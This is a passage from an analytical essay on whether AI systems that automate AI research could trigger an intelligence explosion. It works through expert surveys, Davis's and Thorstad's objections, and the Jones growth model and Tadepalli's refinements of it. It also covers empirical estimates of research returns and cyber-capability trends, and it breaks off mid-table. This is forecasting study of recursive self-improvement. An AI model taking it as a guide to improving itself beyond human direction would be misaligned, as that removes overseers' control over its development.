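### Expert opinion on a plateau

In the best-known survey result, which comes from the AAAI report, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would succeed in producing artificial general intelligence, according to Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*. The survey had 475 participants. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) explains that a panel of 24 researchers covered 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and also collected views from the wider community.

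Someone could have answered "very unlikely" while expecting a new method to produce human-level AI within five years, or while expecting progress to stop the next day. The responses therefore don't show whether people expected a plateau or when they expected human-level AI. An answer of "very unlikely" is close to Davis's sixth premise, that more data, more computing power and gradual improvements would not be enough. It is unclear how many people the 76% represents, because respondents chose which topics to answer.

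Only 31% of respondents answered the questions on robots and physical bodies. Of these, 75% agreed or strongly agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Yet only 20% said that robotics was essential for such research, even though people who choose this topic are presumably more sympathetic to it than most.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment rather than a poll, holds that plausible paths to 2030 range from "incremental or even plateauing progress to rapid acceleration", with little agreement among experts on which is most likely. It adopts four OECD scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues assigned the scenarios no probabilities, writing only that the evidence was too weak to rule any of them out. The stalling scenario has a precedent in passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to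 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots for practical reasons.

These opinions quickly became dated. The OECD study used information up to October 2025, and in its stalling scenario AI in 2030 is roughly as capable as it was at that time. Models were well past that level by late 2026, so a stall would now start from a higher one. Forecasters have also underestimated recent progress. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts gave AI an even chance of reaching 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. GPT-6 Astra passed that mark on the hardest tier in September 2026. One failed forecast about mathematics is weak evidence about robots or judgement, but it is a reason not to give a survey from early 2025 much weight.

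### Davis's thesis in its strongest current form

Davis wrote of software levelling off considerably below human ability, as if all its abilities would stop at the same level. A version of this argument that fits the evidence of 2026 is that present methods improve quickly where data is plentiful and answers are easy to check, and slowly elsewhere. AI could then be far better than people at proving theorems but worse at learning a job, handling unfamiliar objects or deciding which problem is worth solving. The unevenness can extend to simple facts. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

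This version is harder to refute than the original, which is partly a weakness. There will always be something that AI does badly, and many of the earlier examples, including those about pronouns and pendulums, no longer held within a few years. The thesis is a real forecast only if its proponents name the gaps in advance and predict that they will persist through several generations of models. The best candidates are learning over months of work, general physical skill and judgement on tasks that have no answer key.

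Gaps of this kind would keep AI from matching people at everything, but they would prevent an intelligence explosion only if AI research depends on the missing abilities.

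## Whether AI could improve itself without ordinary understanding

Davis argued that bees would think little of human intelligence if they judged it by how well people find pollen and tell one another where it is. He thought that judging computers by vision and language might be just as misleading. A superintelligent computer might therefore need human language only to talk to any remaining people, and it might manage with much worse vision than a person's.

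Davis did not think AI could improve itself without understanding the physical world. He could imagine computers that discussed only abstractions, but most accounts of a singularity involve mastery of science and technology, which he said required an understanding of the world roughly like people's. He argued that a system without the concepts to tell whether a solar eclipse can come a day after a lunar one cannot understand science and would almost certainly be limited in designing technology. He conceded that computers might have some other way of doing science, but thought it unlikely.

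### Four ways round the obstacle

Davis also considered how a singularity might come about even if programmers never solved these problems themselves:

- A machine with powerful general intelligence could work out how to do vision, language and real-world reasoning.
- A machine with less general intelligence could first make itself smarter, and then work out the same things.
- Researchers could emulate a human brain on a computer and make it a hundred times faster or larger. Davis thought that computers were nearly powerful enough for this, but that neuroscience was not close.
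- Computers could rely on people for what they lack, as programs do through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people to do small tasks.

He saw nothing in machine learning research to suggest that either kind of self-taught machine was close. He treated the partnership with people as a fantasy in which computers consult humans as slow, mostly stupid seers with a mysterious insight into reality. But he knew of a real project somewhat like it. In it, a person looks at satellite pictures of desert at 20 per second, and electrodes pick up a spike in brain activity whenever a picture shows a building.

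All of these routes involve ordinary understanding. An emulated brain would already have it, human helpers would supply it, and the self-taught machines would acquire it. The machine that first makes itself smarter matters most for an intelligence explosion, because it would have to make its early improvements before it understood the world. That could work only if AI research requires little ordinary understanding of things like eclipses and milk bottles.

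### How much of AI research needs such knowledge

Much of AI research takes place entirely on computers. A researcher changes a program, trains a model and checks its score, and a system with no experience of handling physical objects has no obvious disadvantage at this. In *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*, Davis (2023) similarly argued that it was unclear whether weak common sense would matter for AI in pure mathematical research, although it would matter for applying mathematics to the world.

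AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that tests thousands of program variations, is a practical example. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one key calculation in training Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training by 1%. Gemini models also propose AlphaEvolve's variations, so the system had made its own successors slightly faster to train. Davis found these gains impressive but called the range of problems AlphaEvolve can address "remarkably narrow", and he saw little reason to expect it to help with science outside mathematics. That limitation need not prevent self-improvement, though, because the narrow range includes ways to make AI training more efficient.

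Davis's claim is therefore too strong if it covers improvements to algorithms. But people chose AlphaEvolve's problems and supplied the programs that scored its answers. In this respect, the work resembled the partnership that Davis could hardly imagine. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that even discoveries that begin with a very general instruction to a model can depend on hidden expertise in choosing the problem, training the model and checking the result.

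Other parts of AI research, such as deciding which ability the next model most needs, have no convenient score. Even where a score exists, it can be expensive to obtain. METR (2026) notes that researchers may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before they can tell whether a new pre-training method works on the largest models. AI research thus depends on research judgement, which AI lacked in 2026 and which is quite different from ordinary understanding, such as knowing how milk pours.

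### Narrow and broad capabilities

In their model of self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research.

The model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. Higher algorithmic efficiency changes the amount of further efficiency that researchers add each year in two ways. It has a direct effect, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. It also produces models with better narrow capabilities, which find more improvements. With human labour and compute held fixed, efficiency keeps accelerating if

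direct effect + (effect of efficiency on narrow capability × effect of narrow capability on new improvements) > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.4, that 1% more efficiency raises narrow capability by 0.5%, and that 1% more narrow capability raises the yearly improvement by 1.6%. The total effect is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.2. Doubling efficiency would then multiply the amount added each year by about 2.3, and because that more than doubles it, the percentage growth rate would rise. Broad capability isn't part of this sum, so the loop would accelerate just as fast if the models got no better at running a business.

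However, better algorithms normally improve other abilities too. A further elasticity, the pass-through, measures how much broad capability rises with efficiency. Broad capability accelerates along with efficiency unless the pass-through falls fast enough, as it does in this invented example.

| Year | Growth in efficiency | Pass-through | Growth in broad capability | Growth if pass-through stayed at 0.5 |
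|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 200% | 0.25 | 32% | 73% |
| 3 | 300% | 0.125 | 19% | 100% |

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pass-through might fall because AI could surpass people at optimizing algorithms while a lack of data holds back its other practical abilities. Ordinary scaling may be enough for the optimizing, a kind of task that computers already often do better than people. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but admit that this division is much too sharp. A real acceleration would probably extend to whatever is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, so it would have some economic effects, though very uneven ones.

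### Growth spurts and low ceilings

Even a narrow acceleration might not last. AI will probably help with some parts of building a model more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when the improved parts no longer make much difference.

One cause of diminishing returns is that training depends on several processes. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, 50 for each of two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Each time AI doubles the efficiency of that process, it needs half as much compute, so the total falls from 100 to 75, then 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1. The first doubling reduces the total by 25%, but the fourth reduces it by less than 6%. The total cannot fall below 50 unless the other process also improves.

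AlphaEvolve's result shows that an improvement can affect only a small part of training. It made one calculation 23% faster, which cuts that calculation's running time by about 19%. If that shortened training by 1%, the calculation took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%.

The other cause is a low ceiling. A kernel, a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip, can't run faster than the chip's maximum speed allows. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, its speed can at most double. Faster research would only get it to that limit sooner, in about two years at 40% improvement a year instead of about seven at 10%. Many other algorithms have much more room to improve, as the estimated 700-fold rise in training efficiency since 2019 shows.

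The length of a spurt therefore depends on which parts of the work AI can improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in running finished models more efficiently, and smaller ones in designing new architectures. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but cannot reach the upper branches. The robot soon clears the low branches, and running it for twice as long adds little. A taller robot, meaning a better model, produces another jump in progress. These sharp jumps might not be visible in practice, because companies release models often and people's discoveries open up new work for the agents.

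The two researchers illustrate this with NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1% each, one by using a faster library function and the other by combining two operations on the chip.

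METR then tested agents on the same contest and estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The best agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved more per dollar than people up to a budget of at most about $3,000, enough for people to make an improvement of roughly 1.2%. Beyond that, the agents' progress flattened. Apparent gains by the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR rechecked them. These results support the apple-picking account for agents working alone in mid-2026, but they don't show how much a later model could achieve or how much people achieve with an agent's help.

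### Would a narrow acceleration be a singularity?

An AI that improved itself without ordinary understanding would not meet Good's definition, which requires a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Nor would it provide the mastery of science and technology that Davis had in mind. Whether it made technological change in general too fast to predict or control would depend on how much of that change consists of work that AI can do.

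According to *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose analysis and patient trials each take up half the time needed to develop a cancer drug. If AI did the analysis instantly, development would still take half as long as before. Software has fewer delays of this kind, so its progress could speed up much more. The result would be an intelligence explosion confined to software and similar fields, rather than a technological singularity.

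A narrow system could still be dangerous, because computer security is one of the fields where success is easy to check. It also might not stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating while in use. Such an algorithm could provide the ability to learn on the job, which current models lack, and narrow progress would quickly become broad. This is a modern version of Davis's machine that first makes itself smarter.

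### Evidence of spillover in 2026

Some evidence suggests that gains do spread. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the broad Epoch Capabilities Index, and links it to reasoning models such as o1. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5% for its predecessor. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the test's organisers credited better logical reasoning, which helped the model explore and plan. If they are right, a fairly general skill improved. But these tests have checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about broad capabilities in the economic sense.

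Records of actual discoveries look much more uneven. METR compared public data from before and after January 2026 and found that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, reported 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured rapid progress on its own narrow set of hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time for the length of task that models could complete at 4.7 months in February 2026, down from an estimate of 8 months the previous November. Two later models did substantially better than either trend.

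METR judged that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that this was hard to measure. The number of new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, though that doesn't necessarily mean twice as much knowledge. AI also helped to fully or partly solve three problems from well-known lists. But METR found no clear acceleration across seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, continued to gain about 50 Elo points a year.

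This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that a single narrow capability covers everything easy to check. The feedback loop depends on better algorithms, and they showed the least visible speed-up. METR calls this something of a puzzle and suggests that companies may have spent far more on finding security flaws, that models may be worse at optimization, or that AI laboratories may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Secrecy is a serious possibility because an efficient training method is worth more to a company if its competitors don't have it. The public record therefore cannot rule out an acceleration inside the laboratories.

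There is less evidence of practical effects or of faster progress in science as a whole. In the first half of 2026, 45% more security flaws were published than in the previous six months, but the number known to have been used in attacks rose by only 10%, although attacks often come months after a flaw is published. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analysed open academic papers and found that output had grown fastest in AI itself. Papers did not seem to contain more results, as measured by figures, tables and theorems. These counts would not show whether each result had improved in quality, and they date from June, before many of the year's strongest models were available.

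## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find

Better AI researchers produce an intelligence explosion only if the gain from each improvement outweighs the added difficulty of finding the next one. This condition is the third claim in Good's argument. Sceptics point out that discoveries have become harder to make in many fields. The main reply is that AI is different because better AI also means more researchers. A standard economic model reduces the dispute to comparing two numbers, but nobody has measured either of them well.

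### Thorstad on diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He considers the prediction of such growth an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Some defenders make a weaker claim. *rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, describes the singularity only as a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research.

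Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest take longer to catch. Research productivity, the progress that a given amount of effort produces, falls in the same way. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

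The example closest to AI is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because companies devoted far more labour and capital to them.

AI researchers might be better than people at mastering a large body of existing knowledge, and Thorstad accepts that this would help. But he argues that fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents", so a new kind of researcher would still find the easy discoveries first. Even a small decline in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

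Thorstad also finds the positive case weak. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by noting that a small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer when an average person could have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that gains stay proportionate over a long process. Nick Bostrom had claimed that a roughly constant design effort doubled computing capacity every 18 months, which would mean that cleverer designers could do it faster. But design effort was growing throughout, as Harris explains in *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper.

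### Chollet's simulation

François Chollet, who later designed the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that science advances at a constant rate even though the number of scientists and their computing power grow exponentially. He thought physics might have progressed slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years.

Chollet illustrated the point with a simulated field containing 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random importance and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another, and each made the most important combination of remaining discoveries that 100 points of effort allowed. Over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries had an average total importance of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246. He concluded that the impact of discoveries falls exponentially, and that a self-improving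 AI would stagnate unless people gave it exponentially growing computing power.

The simulation is weak evidence for this. Chollet acknowledged that he had no data on real discoveries. The three scores he gives do not fall exponentially, since the second researcher achieved 61% less than the first but the third only 21% less than the second. A finite pool of discoveries guarantees that progress will eventually slow, but it does not determine when. Chollet conceded that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make.

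Chollet's straight line also depends on the scale used to measure progress, as Felten's did with chess ratings. Chollet judged progress by how much better people understand the world, but even a modest advance in understanding can make AI much cheaper to run, and so make much more research possible.

### Walsh's six arguments

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he thought runaway growth improbable. He gave six arguments:

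- Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.
- Human intelligence is just one point on a wide spectrum, so there is no reason to expect growth to take off when machines pass it.
- Skill at a task differs from the ability to improve that skill. Deep learning had made computers better at recognising speech, but people had to make the improvements to deep learning.
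- Returns may diminish, as in the example from Chalmers in which each generation's gain is half the last.
- Intelligence may have limits, and these need not be far above human level.
- Some problems are so complex that even exponential growth in computing power would not be enough, and others are impossible for any ordinary computer.

The argument about skill and self-improvement has held up least well, because AlphaEvolve has since made its own successors slightly faster to train. The arguments about limits and complexity are more about where an explosion would end than whether it could start, and Walsh acknowledges that AI often needs only approximate solutions to problems that are intractable in the worst case. Diminishing returns could prevent an explosion from starting. Almost everyone in this debate accepts that returns diminish, but they disagree about how fast.

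### A workforce that grows with the software

Thorstad is right that improvements get harder to find, but in AI research each one also increases the capacity to find the next. A discovery in chemistry does not usually create more chemists, whereas a method that halves the compute needed to run an AI model doubles the number of copies that the same chips can run. The next discovery could then require twice as much work without taking any longer.

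Human history contains a slower loop of this kind. Ord describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people. Kremer's equations produced hyperbolic growth. Thorstad draws a warning from the same history. A model published in 1960 implied an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Both readings are fair, because the loop worked for a very long time and then failed when richer societies began to have fewer children.

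Moore's law is also weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of transistors. If the chips had been doing the research, each doubling of their capacity would have supplied far more extra effort than the next one required. Engineers did the research, and more transistors did not produce more engineers, but the calculation shows that a steep fall in research productivity is compatible with runaway growth. The eighteen-fold figure is also open to doubt. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a critique arguing that such results change under other reasonable measures of research effort, especially for Moore's law.

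### The standard model

Most recent attempts to settle the question start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- A is the level of technology. For AI research, it can stand for the amount of research work that AI does per unit of compute.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
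- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Lower values allow for researchers duplicating one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the faster the pond empties.

Dividing the rate of improvement by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed team of researchers, this rate falls as A rises, so the sceptics are right in that case.

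Now suppose that AI does all the research. If C is the compute available to run it, the labour supply is L = CA, and the formula becomes:

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, so that the chips stay the same and only the software improves, growth is exponential when the exponent on A equals 1 and faster than exponential when it is higher. The exponent exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which means the growing workforce speeds research up by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

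This example assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which by itself makes research 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as fast. If β is 0.4, the greater difficulty of finding improvements divides the growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. Growth is then about 15% faster overall, so the second doubling takes 10.4 months. If β is 0.8, the greater difficulty divides the growth rate by about 1.74, and the second doubling takes 13.8 months. The table continues both cases and includes one between them in which growth is exactly exponential.

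| Doubling | Months, β = 0.4 | Months, β = 0.6 | Months, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 20.9 |
| Total | about 46 | 60 | about 81 |

With β at 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Infinitely many such doublings would take about 93 months in total, so A would become infinite in just under eight years. Something would prevent this, possibly the time needed to produce each new AI system, which Ord calls the generation time. With β at 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so A keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

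Two doublings take 22 months in the fastest case and 26 in the slowest. But ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about six years in the fastest case and twenty in the slowest.

The letter r has different meanings in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1+λ−β, which is 1.2 when β is 0.4 and 0.8 when β is 0.8. Erdil and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, and which is 1.5 in the fast case and 0.75 in the slow one. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but the ratio shows only whether growth runs away, not how quickly. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, for example, the ratio is still 1.5 but the exponent is only 1.1, so each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last, instead of 13% as in the fast case.

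Ord points out that, because A measures how efficiently AI does research, the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the model makes an explosion look more likely by assuming that AI can do every part of the research and by leaving out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

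### Estimates from past research

The ratio λ/β is much easier to estimate than λ or β alone. For technology to grow at a steady percentage rate, L^λ must grow at the same rate as A^β, so the ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Erdil and colleagues applied this to the United States economy between 1948 and 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives a return of 0.27. A more elaborate statistical method gave about 0.25. If returns were this low for AI software, the feedback loop would quickly weaken.

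Returns in software appear to be higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several estimates of these returns. One, by Erdil and colleagues, uses the chess program Stockfish, whose efficiency improved from 2013 to 2024 and jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Another, in a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares how quickly software improved in particular domains with the growth of research inputs. The others, all from 2025, are one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

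| Estimate | Field | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | software, by domain | none given | 1–4 |

The central values lean towards runaway growth, but three of the five ranges extend well below 1. Whether the return is above or below 1 makes less difference over the first few years than it might seem. With λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of 12 months, returns of 0.83, 1.26 and 1.89 would give five doublings in about 72, 51 and 42 months. Even the lowest return would make software 32 times as efficient in about six years. The return determines whether progress eventually slows, but early progress depends at least as much on how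 long the first doubling takes.

The data behind these figures have serious weaknesses. Erdil and colleagues explain that it is often unclear which inputs to count. For chess, one could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count tends to grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in effort lowers the estimated return. The estimate can also be too high. If software improved partly because researchers had more compute for experiments, crediting all of the improvement to the researchers exaggerates what additional researchers could achieve.

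λ and β are also very hard to estimate separately when effort and technology both rise smoothly. The American series are so closely correlated that, for this purpose, 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. Separate estimates are needed because the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β, which cannot be calculated from their ratio alone.

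Erdil and colleagues could not statistically rule out that λ was zero in the American data, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. They report that software researchers often face the same problem. It is more likely that the measures of effort are poor than that research achieves nothing, and if the measures are poor, so are the ratios calculated from them. Every estimate in the table also comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, so applying it to AI labour is an extrapolation.

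### Tadepalli's two conditions

The standard model treats all research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, points out the awkward implication that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

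His alternative divides AI research into many tasks that depend on one another. Progress then has two parts. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on the tasks that AI can already perform. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. The requirement that λ exceed β becomes two requirements, and growth runs away only if research meets both:

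- efficiency: λη > β
- capability: λμ > (1−σ)β

When the level of technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of human-only tasks shrinks by μ (mu) percent. The parameter σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the same as in the standard model. The capability condition is new, and because of it, an AI that becomes more efficient very quickly might still not start an explosion.

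Tadepalli turns each condition into a return that must exceed 1. He combines four published estimates to estimate that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives a return of 1.07, so efficiency barely meets its condition.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that the lengths of research tasks are distributed like those of 96 METR tasks. On those assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute. This gives a capability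 return of 3.45, which is above 1.

That figure may well be too high. Time horizons doubled every 131 days in the data Tadepalli uses, which implies that the human-only share of research shrinks by about 92% a year. But in OpenAI's records of its own research, its agents' failure rate on tasks of two to four hours fell only from 77% to 54% between March and October 2026. At Tadepalli's rate, it would have fallen to about 18%. Failure at one task length is only a rough stand-in for the human-only share of all research, but if that share had shrunk as slowly as OpenAI's failure rate, the capability return would be about 0.8, and capability would fail the test.

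Since all the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7% and neither in 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the evidence and on a model that omits the compute used for experiments and cannot represent fully automated research.

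The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, against 24% for all the other inputs together. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The published estimates disagree enormously:

- The falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on science questions implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which on its own would give a return of about 1.4.
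- A study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations implies growth of only about 9% a year from improvements that work equally well at any scale. That would give a return of about 0.1.

The study with the low figure found that most of the gains from 2012 to 2023 came from methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If that is inherent in AI research, software would improve much more slowly once compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for these methods because they expected to have more compute every year. With fixed compute, researchers or their AI systems might look for other kinds of methods.

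### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues apply the idea to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In their version, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, which means a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI and a tripling adds about seven points. The remaining term must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

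When efficiency triples, the resulting models have to be good enough to triple the research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from observed gains, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

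The 9% is probably an overestimate for that period. Staff reported the fourfold gain themselves, and they were using a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The gain also refers to their own tasks, and research requires more than labour. But an average over the whole period hides any recent strengthening of the effect. If the entire gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

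Estimating the same term from spending also suggests a weak loop. Older research on the trade-off between training a model and running it implies that one extra ECI point is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies of the existing model. The benefit to research as a whole is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. If the share is 10%, each point would raise research effort by only 1.5–3%. Even with the 30% figure, the share would have to exceed one half to reach the threshold. The calculation is very rough, because companies do not publish this share and the 15–30% range combines two studies of different tasks and generations of models. But it shows why the loop could strengthen as companies spend more on AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six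 months.

The threshold also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year but cite estimates of up to tenfold. The table shows the threshold at different rates, assuming that research inputs still triple each year and the response of capability to efficiency stays at 6.5.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Required gain per ECI point |
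|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.63 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.63 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7.3% |

If efficiency had grown sixfold a year, the observed 9% gain would be almost enough, and at tenfold it would be more than enough. Faster growth in research inputs raises the required gain. If inputs had grown sixfold a year while efficiency only tripled, each unit of effort would have achieved less, and the required gain would be about 25%.

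The lowest thresholds are hard to reconcile with the ECI. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency had also grown tenfold a year, and both affected capability as strongly as the calibration assumes, the index would have risen by about 25 points a year, but it has risen by about 15. Threefold progress implies about 17 points. Tenfold progress would fit a 15-point rise only if the response of capability to efficiency were lowered from 6.5 to about 3.9, and the threshold would then be 12%, again above the observed 9%. This check is weaker for the most recent models, because companies have published little about their training compute since 2024. If compute growth has slowed, algorithms must have improved faster to produce the same scores, and the loop could be closer to sustaining itself than the 15% threshold suggests.

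## What could block or slow the feedback loop

The standard growth model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. If a laboratory has enough chips for ten test models a month, a million brilliant AI researchers could choose better tests and learn more from each, but they would eventually have to wait for results. The loop could also slow if people still have to make some decisions, or if each round of improvement takes a minimum amount of time.

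### When thinking cannot replace experiments

Economists often describe the trade-off between two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

research effort = [γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and labour includes the work of AI researchers. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, scarce compute caps research effort. If σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

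The table gives both inputs equal weight and holds compute fixed while labour grows. Research effort starts at 1.

| Labour | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Effort, σ = 0.83 | Effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
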